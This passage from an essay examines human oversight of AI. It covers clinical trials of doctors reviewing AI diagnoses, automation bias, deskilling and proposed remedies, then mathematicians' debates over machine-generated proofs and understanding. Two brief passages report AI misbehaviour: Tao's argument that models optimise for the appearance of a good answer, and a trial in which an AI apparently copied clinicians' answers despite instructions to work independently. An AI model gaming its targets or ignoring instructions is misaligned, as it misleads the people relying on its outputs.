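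But the study's counts also imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases CORA got wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the cases it got right. Their review therefore left 128 errors, whereas accepting all of CORA's answers would have left 92. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors such a tool should compare doctors using it with doctors working alone, and by that standard CORA was a clear success. But a test of whether a doctor's sign-off improves on the AI should compare the doctors' final answers with the AI's, and here sign-off made the results worse. These were exam questions, though, and the underlying model may have seen some of them in training. They also came with a list of possible answers, which doctors don't have when they see patients.

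In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear disease from stored images with advice from an AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they usually deferred to it, and they were right in 379 of the 395 cases where they did. They were right in only 33 of the 104 cases where they rejected its advice. Skill made a visible difference in these rejections, with professors and senior residents right in 25 of 56 and junior residents in 8 of 48.

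*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) influenced later research on doctors working with chatbots. In the trial, fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of the physicians using GPT-4 and half using their usual reference works. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. The researchers suggested that physicians might have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but tested neither explanation.

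Later trials found that AI could help. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the earlier trial's cases with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with the clinician's and commented on the differences. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82 per cent when they gave their own first, and 75 per cent with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, not significantly different from either group that used it. This design closed most of the gap between clinicians and the AI, but the trial found no sign that clinicians improved on the AI's score.

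The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from many fields. People with AI beat people without it in 85 per cent of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Medicine still has few comparable trials. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled two trials of diagnosis and management and found an average gain of about 5 points from working with a language model. The next trial could plausibly show anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

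Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated cases. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the main exception, a trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. A language model built into the record system flagged possible concerns, while clinicians kept the final say. Experienced clinicians who did not know which patients were in which group rated the notes and treatment plans better when the treating clinicians had AI support. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with AI support and 2.0 per cent without, not a significant difference. The researchers think a trial might need over 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on serious outcomes.

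Most of these trials used GPT-4 or models of similar age, which newer models have long since surpassed. A more accurate AI would probably improve doctors' performance more, compared with working alone, and leave them fewer mistakes to catch.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. Researchers can measure it directly by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. This group scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for those with unaltered advice.

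All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and criticising its output. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the effect. The trial does show that the training did not remove the effect.

Sánchez also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a real product would be, and no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that experts are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but not how often they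 err in practice.

An AI system can also mislead a reviewer by failing to raise an alarm. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service detected 71 per cent of a set of cancers by themselves, but only 39 per cent with help from an AI that had missed those cancers. To catch a cancer the AI has missed, a reviewer must search the whole image as if the AI were not there, because there is no wrong statement to question.

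Seeing an AI's evidence does not always keep a reviewer from accepting a wrong answer. In Chanda's study, physicians judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought the sources did not support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source did. Both groups of cases were small. Citations help a reviewer who has the time and skill to judge whether they support the answer, but otherwise they may make a wrong answer more convincing.

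People sometimes agree with a wrong AI because the case is hard and they would have made the same mistake without it, so such agreement is not always a sign of bias. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this with 13 Spanish family physicians and 260 simulated consultations. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of cases, compared with 38.8 per cent for those who never saw it, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis among the physician's top three from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent, although the comparison group could not look anything up and the researchers' affiliations include the assistant's maker.

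Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard in which 227 radiologists gained no accuracy on average from an AI that outperformed most of them, because they gave its output too little weight. A hospital that urged its staff to be more sceptical might only lead them to override more correct answers.

Rules on sign-off often assume that someone who must answer for a decision will check it more carefully. Liu and Wu tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, in which 96 physicians in China diagnosed ten written cases with advice from GPT-5.2. Physicians told that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6 per cent of the time, and those told nothing were right 59.2 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent among physicians who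 were reminded of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed. The physicians worked online on cases from a licensing exam, where they could not harm patients or be sued, so real responsibility may have more effect. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that naming a responsible person is enough to make that person find errors.

### Doctors who stop using AI

Reviewers may also lose the skill that oversight depends on, which is known as deskilling. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI helps by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used AI and 40.4 per cent when they did not.

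In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after AI came into routine use. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 unassisted procedures in the three months before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance. But the study was observational, so the endoscopists may have seen different kinds of patients in the second period, or detection may have been falling for some other reason.

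A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before and 27.2 per cent after. Inexperienced endoscopists' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their first, so they had not learned anything lasting from the AI either.

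The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI, while the Polish ones were still using it in other procedures, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, where doctors' attention might slip first. The Polish situation is more relevant to oversight, because a reviewer works alongside the AI every day and doesn't get months without it to recover.

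### Proposed remedies

The obvious way to counter deskilling is for doctors to practise regularly without AI, though no trial seems to have shown that this preserves skill. Sánchez suggests that hospitals also audit doctors' unaided performance and record how often they disagree with the AI, but describes this as an unvalidated proposal. Practising on patients would also leave some adenomas unfound, in about 14 more patients for every 100 colonoscopies done without AI, at the rates in the 685-patient trial. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded cases, much as airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators.

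*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and asking them to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. The evidence for recording a judgement first is mixed. In Everett's trial, clinicians who answered before seeing the AI did no better than those who saw it first, and scored 8.9 points worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI also seemed to borrow from the clinicians' answers despite being instructed to work independently, so a hospital that wants two separate opinions should keep the clinician and the AI from seeing each other's answers. Even so, writing down an unaided answer would give the hospital a continuous record of the doctor's skill, which a signature on the AI's answer does not.

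The evidence for a second independent reading is much stronger, though it is mostly about using AI to replace part of that reading. Swedish breast screening normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women to either this double reading or an approach in which software scored scans for risk, one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. According to Sánchez, the AI approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 under double reading. The trial covered one national programme and one AI system, and did not measure deaths.

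MASAI supports spending people's time where the risk is highest. Rajpurkar would go further and let AI read the cases it is confident about, leaving the rest to clinicians. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts alone, and if it has several, a person chooses one. For some tasks this is more accurate than letting the person choose freely. The method also gives the reviewer more time per case, but it would break the World Medical Association's rule that a physician review every output.

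When people review only the cases where an AI is uncertain, nobody checks the ones where it is confident and wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. An external study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians had seen its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out its error rate. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which specialists monitor results over many cases and can have the system retrained. A random sample of the confident cases, read by someone who has not seen the AI's answer, would help with both kinds of oversight.

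### Where the next reviewers come from

All of these remedies depend on people who can do the work unaided, and people mostly learn it by doing the routine cases that AI takes over first. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, pointed out in 1983 that the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, but their successors have not. A junior radiologist learns what a normal chest X-ray looks like by reading thousands of them, and a young editor learns by writing the headlines and summaries that the Associated Press now lets AI draft.

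The loss of reviewers' skills would take decades to show. If careers last 35 years and people retire at a steady rate, then ten years after AI takes over the routine work, only about two in seven reviewers will have trained since the change. After 35 years, all of them will have. A profession could therefore report good oversight for many years while relying on skills it no longer teaches.

Current studies offer little evidence about how learning with AI affects skill, because they test people who learned without it. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. The Polish study measured the loss of a skill, and never acquiring one may be worse. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use a model as an answer engine may not learn to generate their own list of possible diagnoses or to revise it as a patient changes.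 This fear is plausible, but its support comes largely from opinion pieces and surveys. AI could also teach well if trainees had to answer first and then compare their answers with the model's.

Some skills, like counting blood cells by hand, are not worth keeping. If an AI system became so accurate that human review only added errors, hospitals would have little reason to train reviewers for routine cases. They would still need people who could take over when the system failed and check whether it was as accurate as its maker claimed. In most of the trials described here, experienced physicians decided which answers were correct. A biopsy or the patient's later history can sometimes confirm a diagnosis instead, but many diagnoses can only be confirmed by such physicians, and a hospital without them would have to accept the AI's error rate without checking it.

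## Understanding as the purpose of mathematics

Hospitals need experienced physicians partly because somebody has to decide whether an AI system's answers are right. In mathematics, a computer can often check this. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, uses the definition of a proof that David Hilbert gave about a hundred years ago. A proof is a list of formal statements that ends in the theorem. Each statement must be an axiom of logic or follow from two earlier statements, A and "A implies the new statement". A program can check such a list by comparing symbols, regardless of what they mean.

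Mathematicians can know that a theorem is true even when nobody can say why. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42 per cent of the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October, or about 156, came with a complete proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Nobody could have read that many proofs in the four days before their article came out. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but can do so without reading the proof.

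Physicians and journalists can defend human review as a way of catching errors, because they have no equivalent of the software that checks mathematical proofs. Mathematicians who want people to stay involved after a proof has passed the checker need a different reason. They usually say that the purpose of mathematics is understanding.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

A simple sum shows the difference between knowing that a result is true and understanding why. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 on a calculator gives 5,050, and anyone who doubts the answer can try another calculator. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99, 3 with 98 and so on makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Both methods establish the total, but the pairing also shows why it is 50 × 101 and how to find the total for the numbers up to 1,000.

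The geometer William Thurston held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", a remark that opens *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). Such understanding is hard to define exactly. Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, approaches it in *If math is more than proof* through what he calls a motivated explanation, which should leave readers feeling that they could have discovered the idea themselves. A proof usually opens with its definitions, and every statement in it must be correct. A motivated explanation introduces a definition only when the reader has met the problem it solves, and it may start from an idea that fails, so that the reader sees why the correction is needed. It should also explain why anyone would want the theorem. Sanderson concedes that no program will ever check whether an explanation succeeds.

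A proof in Lean is much like a program. Letovsky's *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) compares the two in response to complaints that OpenAI's proofs gave no insight. His doctoral research in the 1980s examined what it means to understand a program, partly through transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they maintained code. Someone who only runs a program needs it to give the right output, while someone who has to change it must know what each part is for. Similarly, a mathematician who only cites a theorem can rely on the checker, but one who wants a similar result under weaker assumptions has to know where the proof used the original ones.

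Even formal code can be correct but of little use to anyone else. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, mentions a report in which the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska and her co-authors distinguish code the checker accepts from code that people can read, maintain and reuse. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) says that the formal proofs AI writes often cannot go into mathlib, the shared library that other formal proofs build on.

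### The Leiden Declaration's five values

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* came out of a September 2025 conference on mechanisation in mathematical research. About 60 people from 10 countries attended, including historians, philosophers and people who had worked in industry or government. The drafters spent the next eight months on the text, with comments from other mathematicians. They began with five values of mathematical research and described a threat to each.

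| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give the highest certainty and show why a result is true | AI produces plausible arguments that may be wrong, and reviewers struggle to tell them from proofs |
| Named authors take credit and responsibility for results | Models return other people's ideas without citing them |
| Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Employers and funders may reward AI use for its own sake, which disadvantages people without access or unwilling to use it |
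| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before anyone can evaluate them |
| Mathematicians build up understanding and judgement, and direct their own research | Companies steer research towards problems that suit AI, and understanding of the field may disappear for good |

If AI systems stopped making mistakes and cited their sources properly, much of what the drafters say about unreliable proofs and missing credit would no longer apply. But the threat to mathematicians' understanding would grow, because they would have less reason to work out proofs themselves.

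The Declaration asks individual mathematicians mostly for good scholarly habits, such as reporting the tools they used and tracking down sources that a model failed to cite. It also asks them to consider whether to use a developer's tools at all, and suggests that keeping to its values may be worth a longer wait for a result. It calls on professional societies to draw up rules on AI in publishing, insist on peer review, and support public laboratories for automated mathematics that are independent of industry. As an example of a standard of rigour, it suggests that societies might require a human description of the central arguments in a proof that came from an automated tool. This is the closest it comes to saying that somebody must understand the proof.

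Governments should regulate the AI industry, pay for public computing, strengthen authors' legal protections and take expert advice instead of relying on press releases. Mathematicians who work for AI companies should be free to speak openly about their employers' policies.

The International Mathematical Union and the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society have endorsed the Declaration. So has an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, which calls the recommendations "intentionally modest". *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) put the number of signatories at around 3,000 in August, and by 24 November it had reached 4,445. Journals are the most likely to enforce the recommendations, by adopting them as publication rules, because an editor can refuse a paper that lacks a human description of its main argument.

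### The Fields medallists' argument

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They had written it in about a week. Terence Tao, a signatory who posted the text on his blog, regretted that there had been no time to consult as widely as the Leiden group had. The text still attracted signatures much faster than the Leiden group's. *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI, puts the total at more than 7,200 after five days.

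Tao's signature drew particular notice. Howlett points out in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. The same week, other mathematicians launched an Association for Human Mathematics.

The medallists hold that the primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding, and that solving problems is a "tool and proxy" for reaching it. Solving a famous problem was a good proxy because whoever solved it had almost certainly found a new idea. Colleagues would then discuss and simplify the solution, ideally until it was fit for a textbook. AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, so they can pursue solutions without pursuing understanding.

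The medallists argue that companies also do damage by rushing to announce solutions, which leaves no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. If no mathematicians are willing to develop the ideas, nobody passes them on. Supervisors also choose problems to develop their students' skills, and the medallists mostly imply, rather than state, that a student gains little from a problem when a machine supplies the answer. They conclude that the companies' race to solve problems harms mathematics.

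They do not oppose AI as such, and say it could improve and speed up genuine mathematical study. They call for urgent action by mathematicians, companies and society but, unlike the Leiden drafters, make no specific recommendations.

### Whether understanding is the goal

Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but could not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he objects to the idea that problem-solving is only a means to understanding. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value conceptual understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems because they help with that. He does not want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that its temperament is wrong.

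*Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a workshop where some participants looked forward to handing over the tedious parts of writing proofs to AI, while others thought those parts might hold something essential to the craft. The paper cautions against simple generalisations about mathematicians' values.

A defender of the declaration can distinguish a mathematician's motives from what the work gives to everyone else. Someone who cares only about solving problems still leaves behind methods that other people learn from. The medallists' premise is much more convincing as a claim about the whole community, and Gowers himself suspects that most of the signatories are worried about collective understanding.

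His objection still bears on whether "misalignment" is the right word. If your goal is to see problems solved, a company that solves them is pursuing your goal, and you have lost the chance to solve them first. Gowers has some experience of this, since his group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models learned to prove theorems without those insights, which removed one of the group's main reasons for the work, though he still finds the question worth studying for its own sake.

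### Theorems nobody has digested

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but denies that machine proofs threaten it. In his reply to the medallists, he argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before, as they moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and then to computer-assisted proofs. The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not digested, and formally verified machine proofs would give them more results to build on.

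He is right about the habit, but it works because someone understands the proof. A number theorist who borrows a theorem from geometry can ask a geometer whether it still holds when one condition fails. If nobody has digested the proof, the number theorist can only ask the model. The model may well answer correctly, but the mathematician still has to decide which variations are worth asking about, which is hard without knowing why the original theorem works. Nguyen also compares the change to satellite navigation, which lets anyone find their longitude, once a major scientific challenge. The engineers who maintain that system understand it, even though its users don't.

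How much is lost when no one reads a proof depends on whether people want the theorem for what it states or for how it is proved. An engineer who needs a guarantee that an algorithm finishes in time may be satisfied with an unread but verified proof. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, gives an example from number theory in which the proof matters more. Roger Apéry proved that the sum of the reciprocals of the cubes, 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 and so on, is not a ratio of two whole numbers. Calegari says that he is interested in the proof rather than its conclusion, and that it has inspired him for more than 30 years because it hints at a deeper theory. Knowing only that the conclusion was true would have given him almost none of that inspiration.

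### Rewards for output

Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they are wrong about whom to blame. He finds it obvious that large corporations have different goals from mathematicians, and naive to complain about it. Universities judge postdocs by their publications, and departments count papers and citations. Doğan argues that it is strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

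Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, gives an example from before language models. He found what he considers his best theorem on the morning of his last invited conference talk, and announced it in an informal remark at the bottom of his final slide. He was too busy to write a proof and hoped a younger mathematician would do it. He later realised that claiming the result had removed anyone else's reason to write it up, since credit goes to whoever proves a theorem first. An AI company that announces hundreds of results may have the same effect on a much larger scale.

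The best reply to Doğan is that rewarding papers used to produce some understanding too, because people could hardly prove a theorem without understanding much of the argument. Hiring committees were using papers as a rough measure of understanding, and AI has made that measure far less reliable. This explains why the old incentives did less harm than they will now, but it doesn't justify keeping them. Doğan considers the declaration a wasted chance to press universities and journals for change, and he seems right, since Fields medallists are well placed to influence how committees judge their colleagues.

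His complaint about naivety is weaker. People can criticise a company that doesn't share their aims. OpenAI also presents its results as advances in mathematics, so mathematicians can fairly judge those results by the standards of their field.

### Whether AI can write the explanations

The medallists' complaint about hurried write-ups has plenty of support. Calegari says the papers OpenAI released in October contain tremendous ideas but are "atrociously written". Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that AI-generated papers have nearly flawless spelling and grammar but often dwell on trivial steps and rush through, or even obscure, the new part of the argument.

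Doğan raises the deeper difficulty that these may be faults of the current models. He asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without also learning to explain them. The medallists do not say. The Leiden drafters supply part of an answer when they describe why mathematics attracts AI developers. A program can check formal proofs, so a developer can generate and check vast numbers of them to train a model. No program can do this for explanations, so developers have to rely on people's judgement, which is slower and less consistent. That is a reason to expect explanations to improve more slowly than proofs, but not to stay bad. Tao himself expects considerable improvement.

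Some mathematicians already say that AI helps them understand. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* is a case study by researchers who followed the Leiden recommendations while using language models, and who report a better understanding of their subject and closer relationships with colleagues. This is modest evidence, since they are judging their own work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a technique he often uses, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that seemed to him as far apart as possible, so AI had carried a person's idea further than his colleagues had.

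The medallists could rightly reply that an explanation is useful only if somebody learns from it, whoever wrote it. But this changes their complaint. If AI learned to explain results as well as it proves them, understanding would be limited by how many people wanted to study the results and how much time they had. Companies would then be less to blame for poor papers, and universities would bear more of the responsibility, because they decide how many mathematicians to employ.

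Tao also warns that a text can be too polished. People who struggle with part of a proof usually leave traces of it, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show the reader where to slow down. An AI rewrite may remove them. His example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. Working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out. Not every student would have persisted, and some would have learned more from a clearer paper.

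### Problems for students

An experience from Gowers's childhood supports the medallists' point about learning from problems. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, that no cube is the sum of two cubes and likewise for every higher power. He started with the gaps between cubes. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 have gaps of 1, 7, 19 and 37. The gaps between those are 6, 12 and 18, and the next row is 6 and 6. By experiment he found that taking gaps repeatedly for *n*th powers always leads to a row that repeats *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. This got him no closer to proving the theorem, but when his teachers reached the topic years later, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

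Gowers learned from the case of cubes because he did not know that Leonhard Euler had proved it two centuries before. Students can clearly learn from solved problems, and every undergraduate course relies on this. But a doctoral thesis has to contain something new. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says that experts expect graduate students to suffer most from the upheaval. Universities could accept a thesis that explains a result AI has proved. The student would learn a good deal of mathematics, but would get less practice in being stuck for months with no answer to look up.

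András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, objects to preserving open problems in order to protect this way of working. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure with AI in weeks but say that what really matters is the understanding they gain from running the experiments themselves. He also imagines a coachman, threatened by the first cars, who insists that the real goal of travel is the journey. Juhász argues that excluding AI holds back a public good if the problems matter to the public, and that if they don't, the public may wonder why it supports the work.

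Neither the Leiden drafters nor the medallists ask anyone to keep AI away from a problem, so the argument applies mainly to people Juhász chooses not to name. His comparison with a cure is also loose. A drug works whether or not anyone knows why, but most theorems in pure mathematics are useless until somebody understands them well enough to apply them. He mentions that cancer researchers use partial differential equations, but generations of people have learned to work with the theory of those equations.

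Maggi (2026) gives a stronger reply in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*. In the dark age he describes, scientific output rises spectacularly in the short term while independent human research declines. The public gets results sooner, but later has fewer people who can judge them or think of new questions. Juhász's choice between useless problems and delayed benefits leaves out this harm to the public, and nobody yet knows how large it would be. Maggi proposes bringing AI into science carefully and giving priority to training new scientists. Juhász, who wants to preserve people's ability to explore mathematics, could probably accept this.

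### After a famous problem falls

The medallists warn that mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground". Juhász replies that most solved problems lead to deeper questions. Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, points to a case where this happened only in part. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to classify the finite simple groups. He declared it complete in 1983, about two decades before others finished one remaining case. With the famous problem gone, most mathematicians turned to other subjects, although rich questions remained. John Conway's favourite was why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists at all.

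This example supports the medallists' fear but not their explanation of it. People solved the problem over a decade, with ample talks and discussions, and interest in the field still declined. AI may cause the same decline in many fields at once. OpenAI's October release claimed proofs of every major open problem that Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, had ever mentioned in public.

Calegari thinks the outcome depends on what mathematicians do next. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a revised proof of the classification, and Calegari wants similar efforts for the new results. He also thinks mathematicians should resist calling a field finished, and universities should reward people who return to questions that others passed over. He expects little from trying to change how trillion-dollar companies behave, but mathematicians control their own hiring, journals and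 teaching.

### What Tao thinks mathematicians should value

Tao developed this more fully in August, about three weeks before the medallists' declaration, in a paper that began as a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. He asks readers what they want from mathematics, supposing that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable fraction of the research, a premise that is no longer hypothetical for most of them after the autumn's results.

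Mathematicians have many goals, including new theories, a better understanding of the world, a healthy community and well-trained successors. In the past, progress on one usually meant progress on the others, so mathematicians could pursue unsolved problems and trust the rest to follow. Tao expects this link to break down through Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. He argues that AI is especially likely to cause this because models optimise for the appearance of a good answer and AI companies make money from achievements that are easy to quote.

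Tao then tries to define what mathematicians want from problem-solving, revising his answer several times. Aiming only to solve as many problems as possible would produce many wrong proofs, so somebody must also verify them. A verified proof may be one that nobody understands, so it needs a clear write-up. A clear paper may still have no effect on the field, so other mathematicians must digest the result and use it in their own work. Finally, the important results should go into textbooks in their most natural form. Tao considers this last stage the most valuable and the hardest to speed up. AI systems depend on it too, since it produced the theories in their training data.

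AI therefore moves the bottleneck to understanding. If a field receives 20 verified proofs a month and its members can digest only five, after a year they have a backlog of 180, which a faster proof checker would not reduce. They can train more people, use AI to help them digest the proofs, or decide which proofs to leave alone. Nguyen welcomes the last option because it makes mathematicians ask what is worth understanding. But choosing sensibly requires knowing the field well.

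Tao wants the profession to give less weight to being the first to solve a problem and more to exposition, refereeing and the slow work of fitting results into a theory. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly counts as contributors the people who understand a solution and help others follow it, alongside those who build the AI tools and those who use them to find the proof. Sanderson thinks that a good motivated explanation should earn about as much academic credit as a new proof once did. He cites the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large guide to the subject on which Gowers spent half his working time for about five years. Gowers says that a Fields medallist feels freer to take on such a project. Other mathematicians would need to know that hiring committees would value the work, and committees would have to judge explanations without anything as definite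 as a proof to go by.

*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) rejects the idea that people can fall back on digestion. It notes that when Tao posted a digestion of a new AI counterexample on his blog, he disclosed that the post reported thoughts he had obtained from AI. It argues that mathematicians value the act of solving problems, and that the best of them will have to avoid AI to go on showing one another what they can do. Tao's post does show that AI can help with digestion too, but his proposal does not require digestion to be a task that only people can do. If the goal is for people to understand a result, it matters little whether a model helped them do so.

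As a rule of thumb, Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed talk on it to experts. Under this rule, a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. An author could satisfy the rule for Anthropic's November proof of the Riemann hypothesis by explaining the ideas and answering questions about them, without anyone reading all 17 million lines. Journals would find the rule difficult to apply because referees see a paper and not a talk, though one peer-reviewed journal, *Mathematical Discourse*, already publishes recorded research talks. A journal could also do no more than refuse to publish the proof. If a program had verified it, other mathematicians would know that the theorem was true and could go on using it.

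## Professional interest and public interest

A rule that somebody must be able to explain each machine proof would help readers and guarantee mathematicians some work. Similarly, journalists who insist on reading AI text before publication protect both their readers and their jobs, and requiring physicians to approve every prescription protects patients and preserves a source of fees. Outsiders may reasonably ask whether a profession sets such limits for the public's benefit or its own.

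### The motives in the texts

Income is the main motive behind the screenwriters' and actors' contracts, and the Statement on AI Training also mentions livelihoods. Credit matters to screenwriters because it brings pay, and to mathematicians because their careers depend on it. In *The Leiden Declaration*, a newsletter post on the mathematicians' text, Bachman describes how someone may spend years on one theorem and get nothing directly except a line on a CV. Promotion, grants and invitations come later, and only if other people know whose theorem it was.

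Physicians, journalists and journal editors argue mostly from quality, because they worry about the errors that AI would let through. Journalists also cite public trust, and mathematicians add the training of successors, since the Leiden drafters think the threats fall hardest on students and early-career researchers. Pleasure in the work is hardly mentioned in collective texts, though individuals such as Gowers are frank about it. It may be a sincere motive that does little to persuade the people who pay for the work.

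Among these professional communities, almost only the mathematicians object to military and surveillance uses of AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* observes that developers train general-purpose models on formal proofs, then sell some of those models for uses that include warfare and mass surveillance. It asks mathematicians to withdraw from harmful work if necessary. This motive is the hardest to explain as self-interest, because acting on it could mean turning down the lucrative jobs that the declaration admits industry has offered. Bachman considers this picture too simple, and points out that Anthropic clashed with the US Defense Department over the use of its model for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

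### Baptists and bootleggers

Economists call an alliance whose members support the same policy for different reasons a "Baptists-and-bootleggers" coalition. According to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, the name comes from Baptists who supported legal limits on alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers who supported them because they made smuggling profitable. When a state considers requiring a licence for a job, a few customers have usually been harmed and want protection, while people already in the job want fewer competitors.

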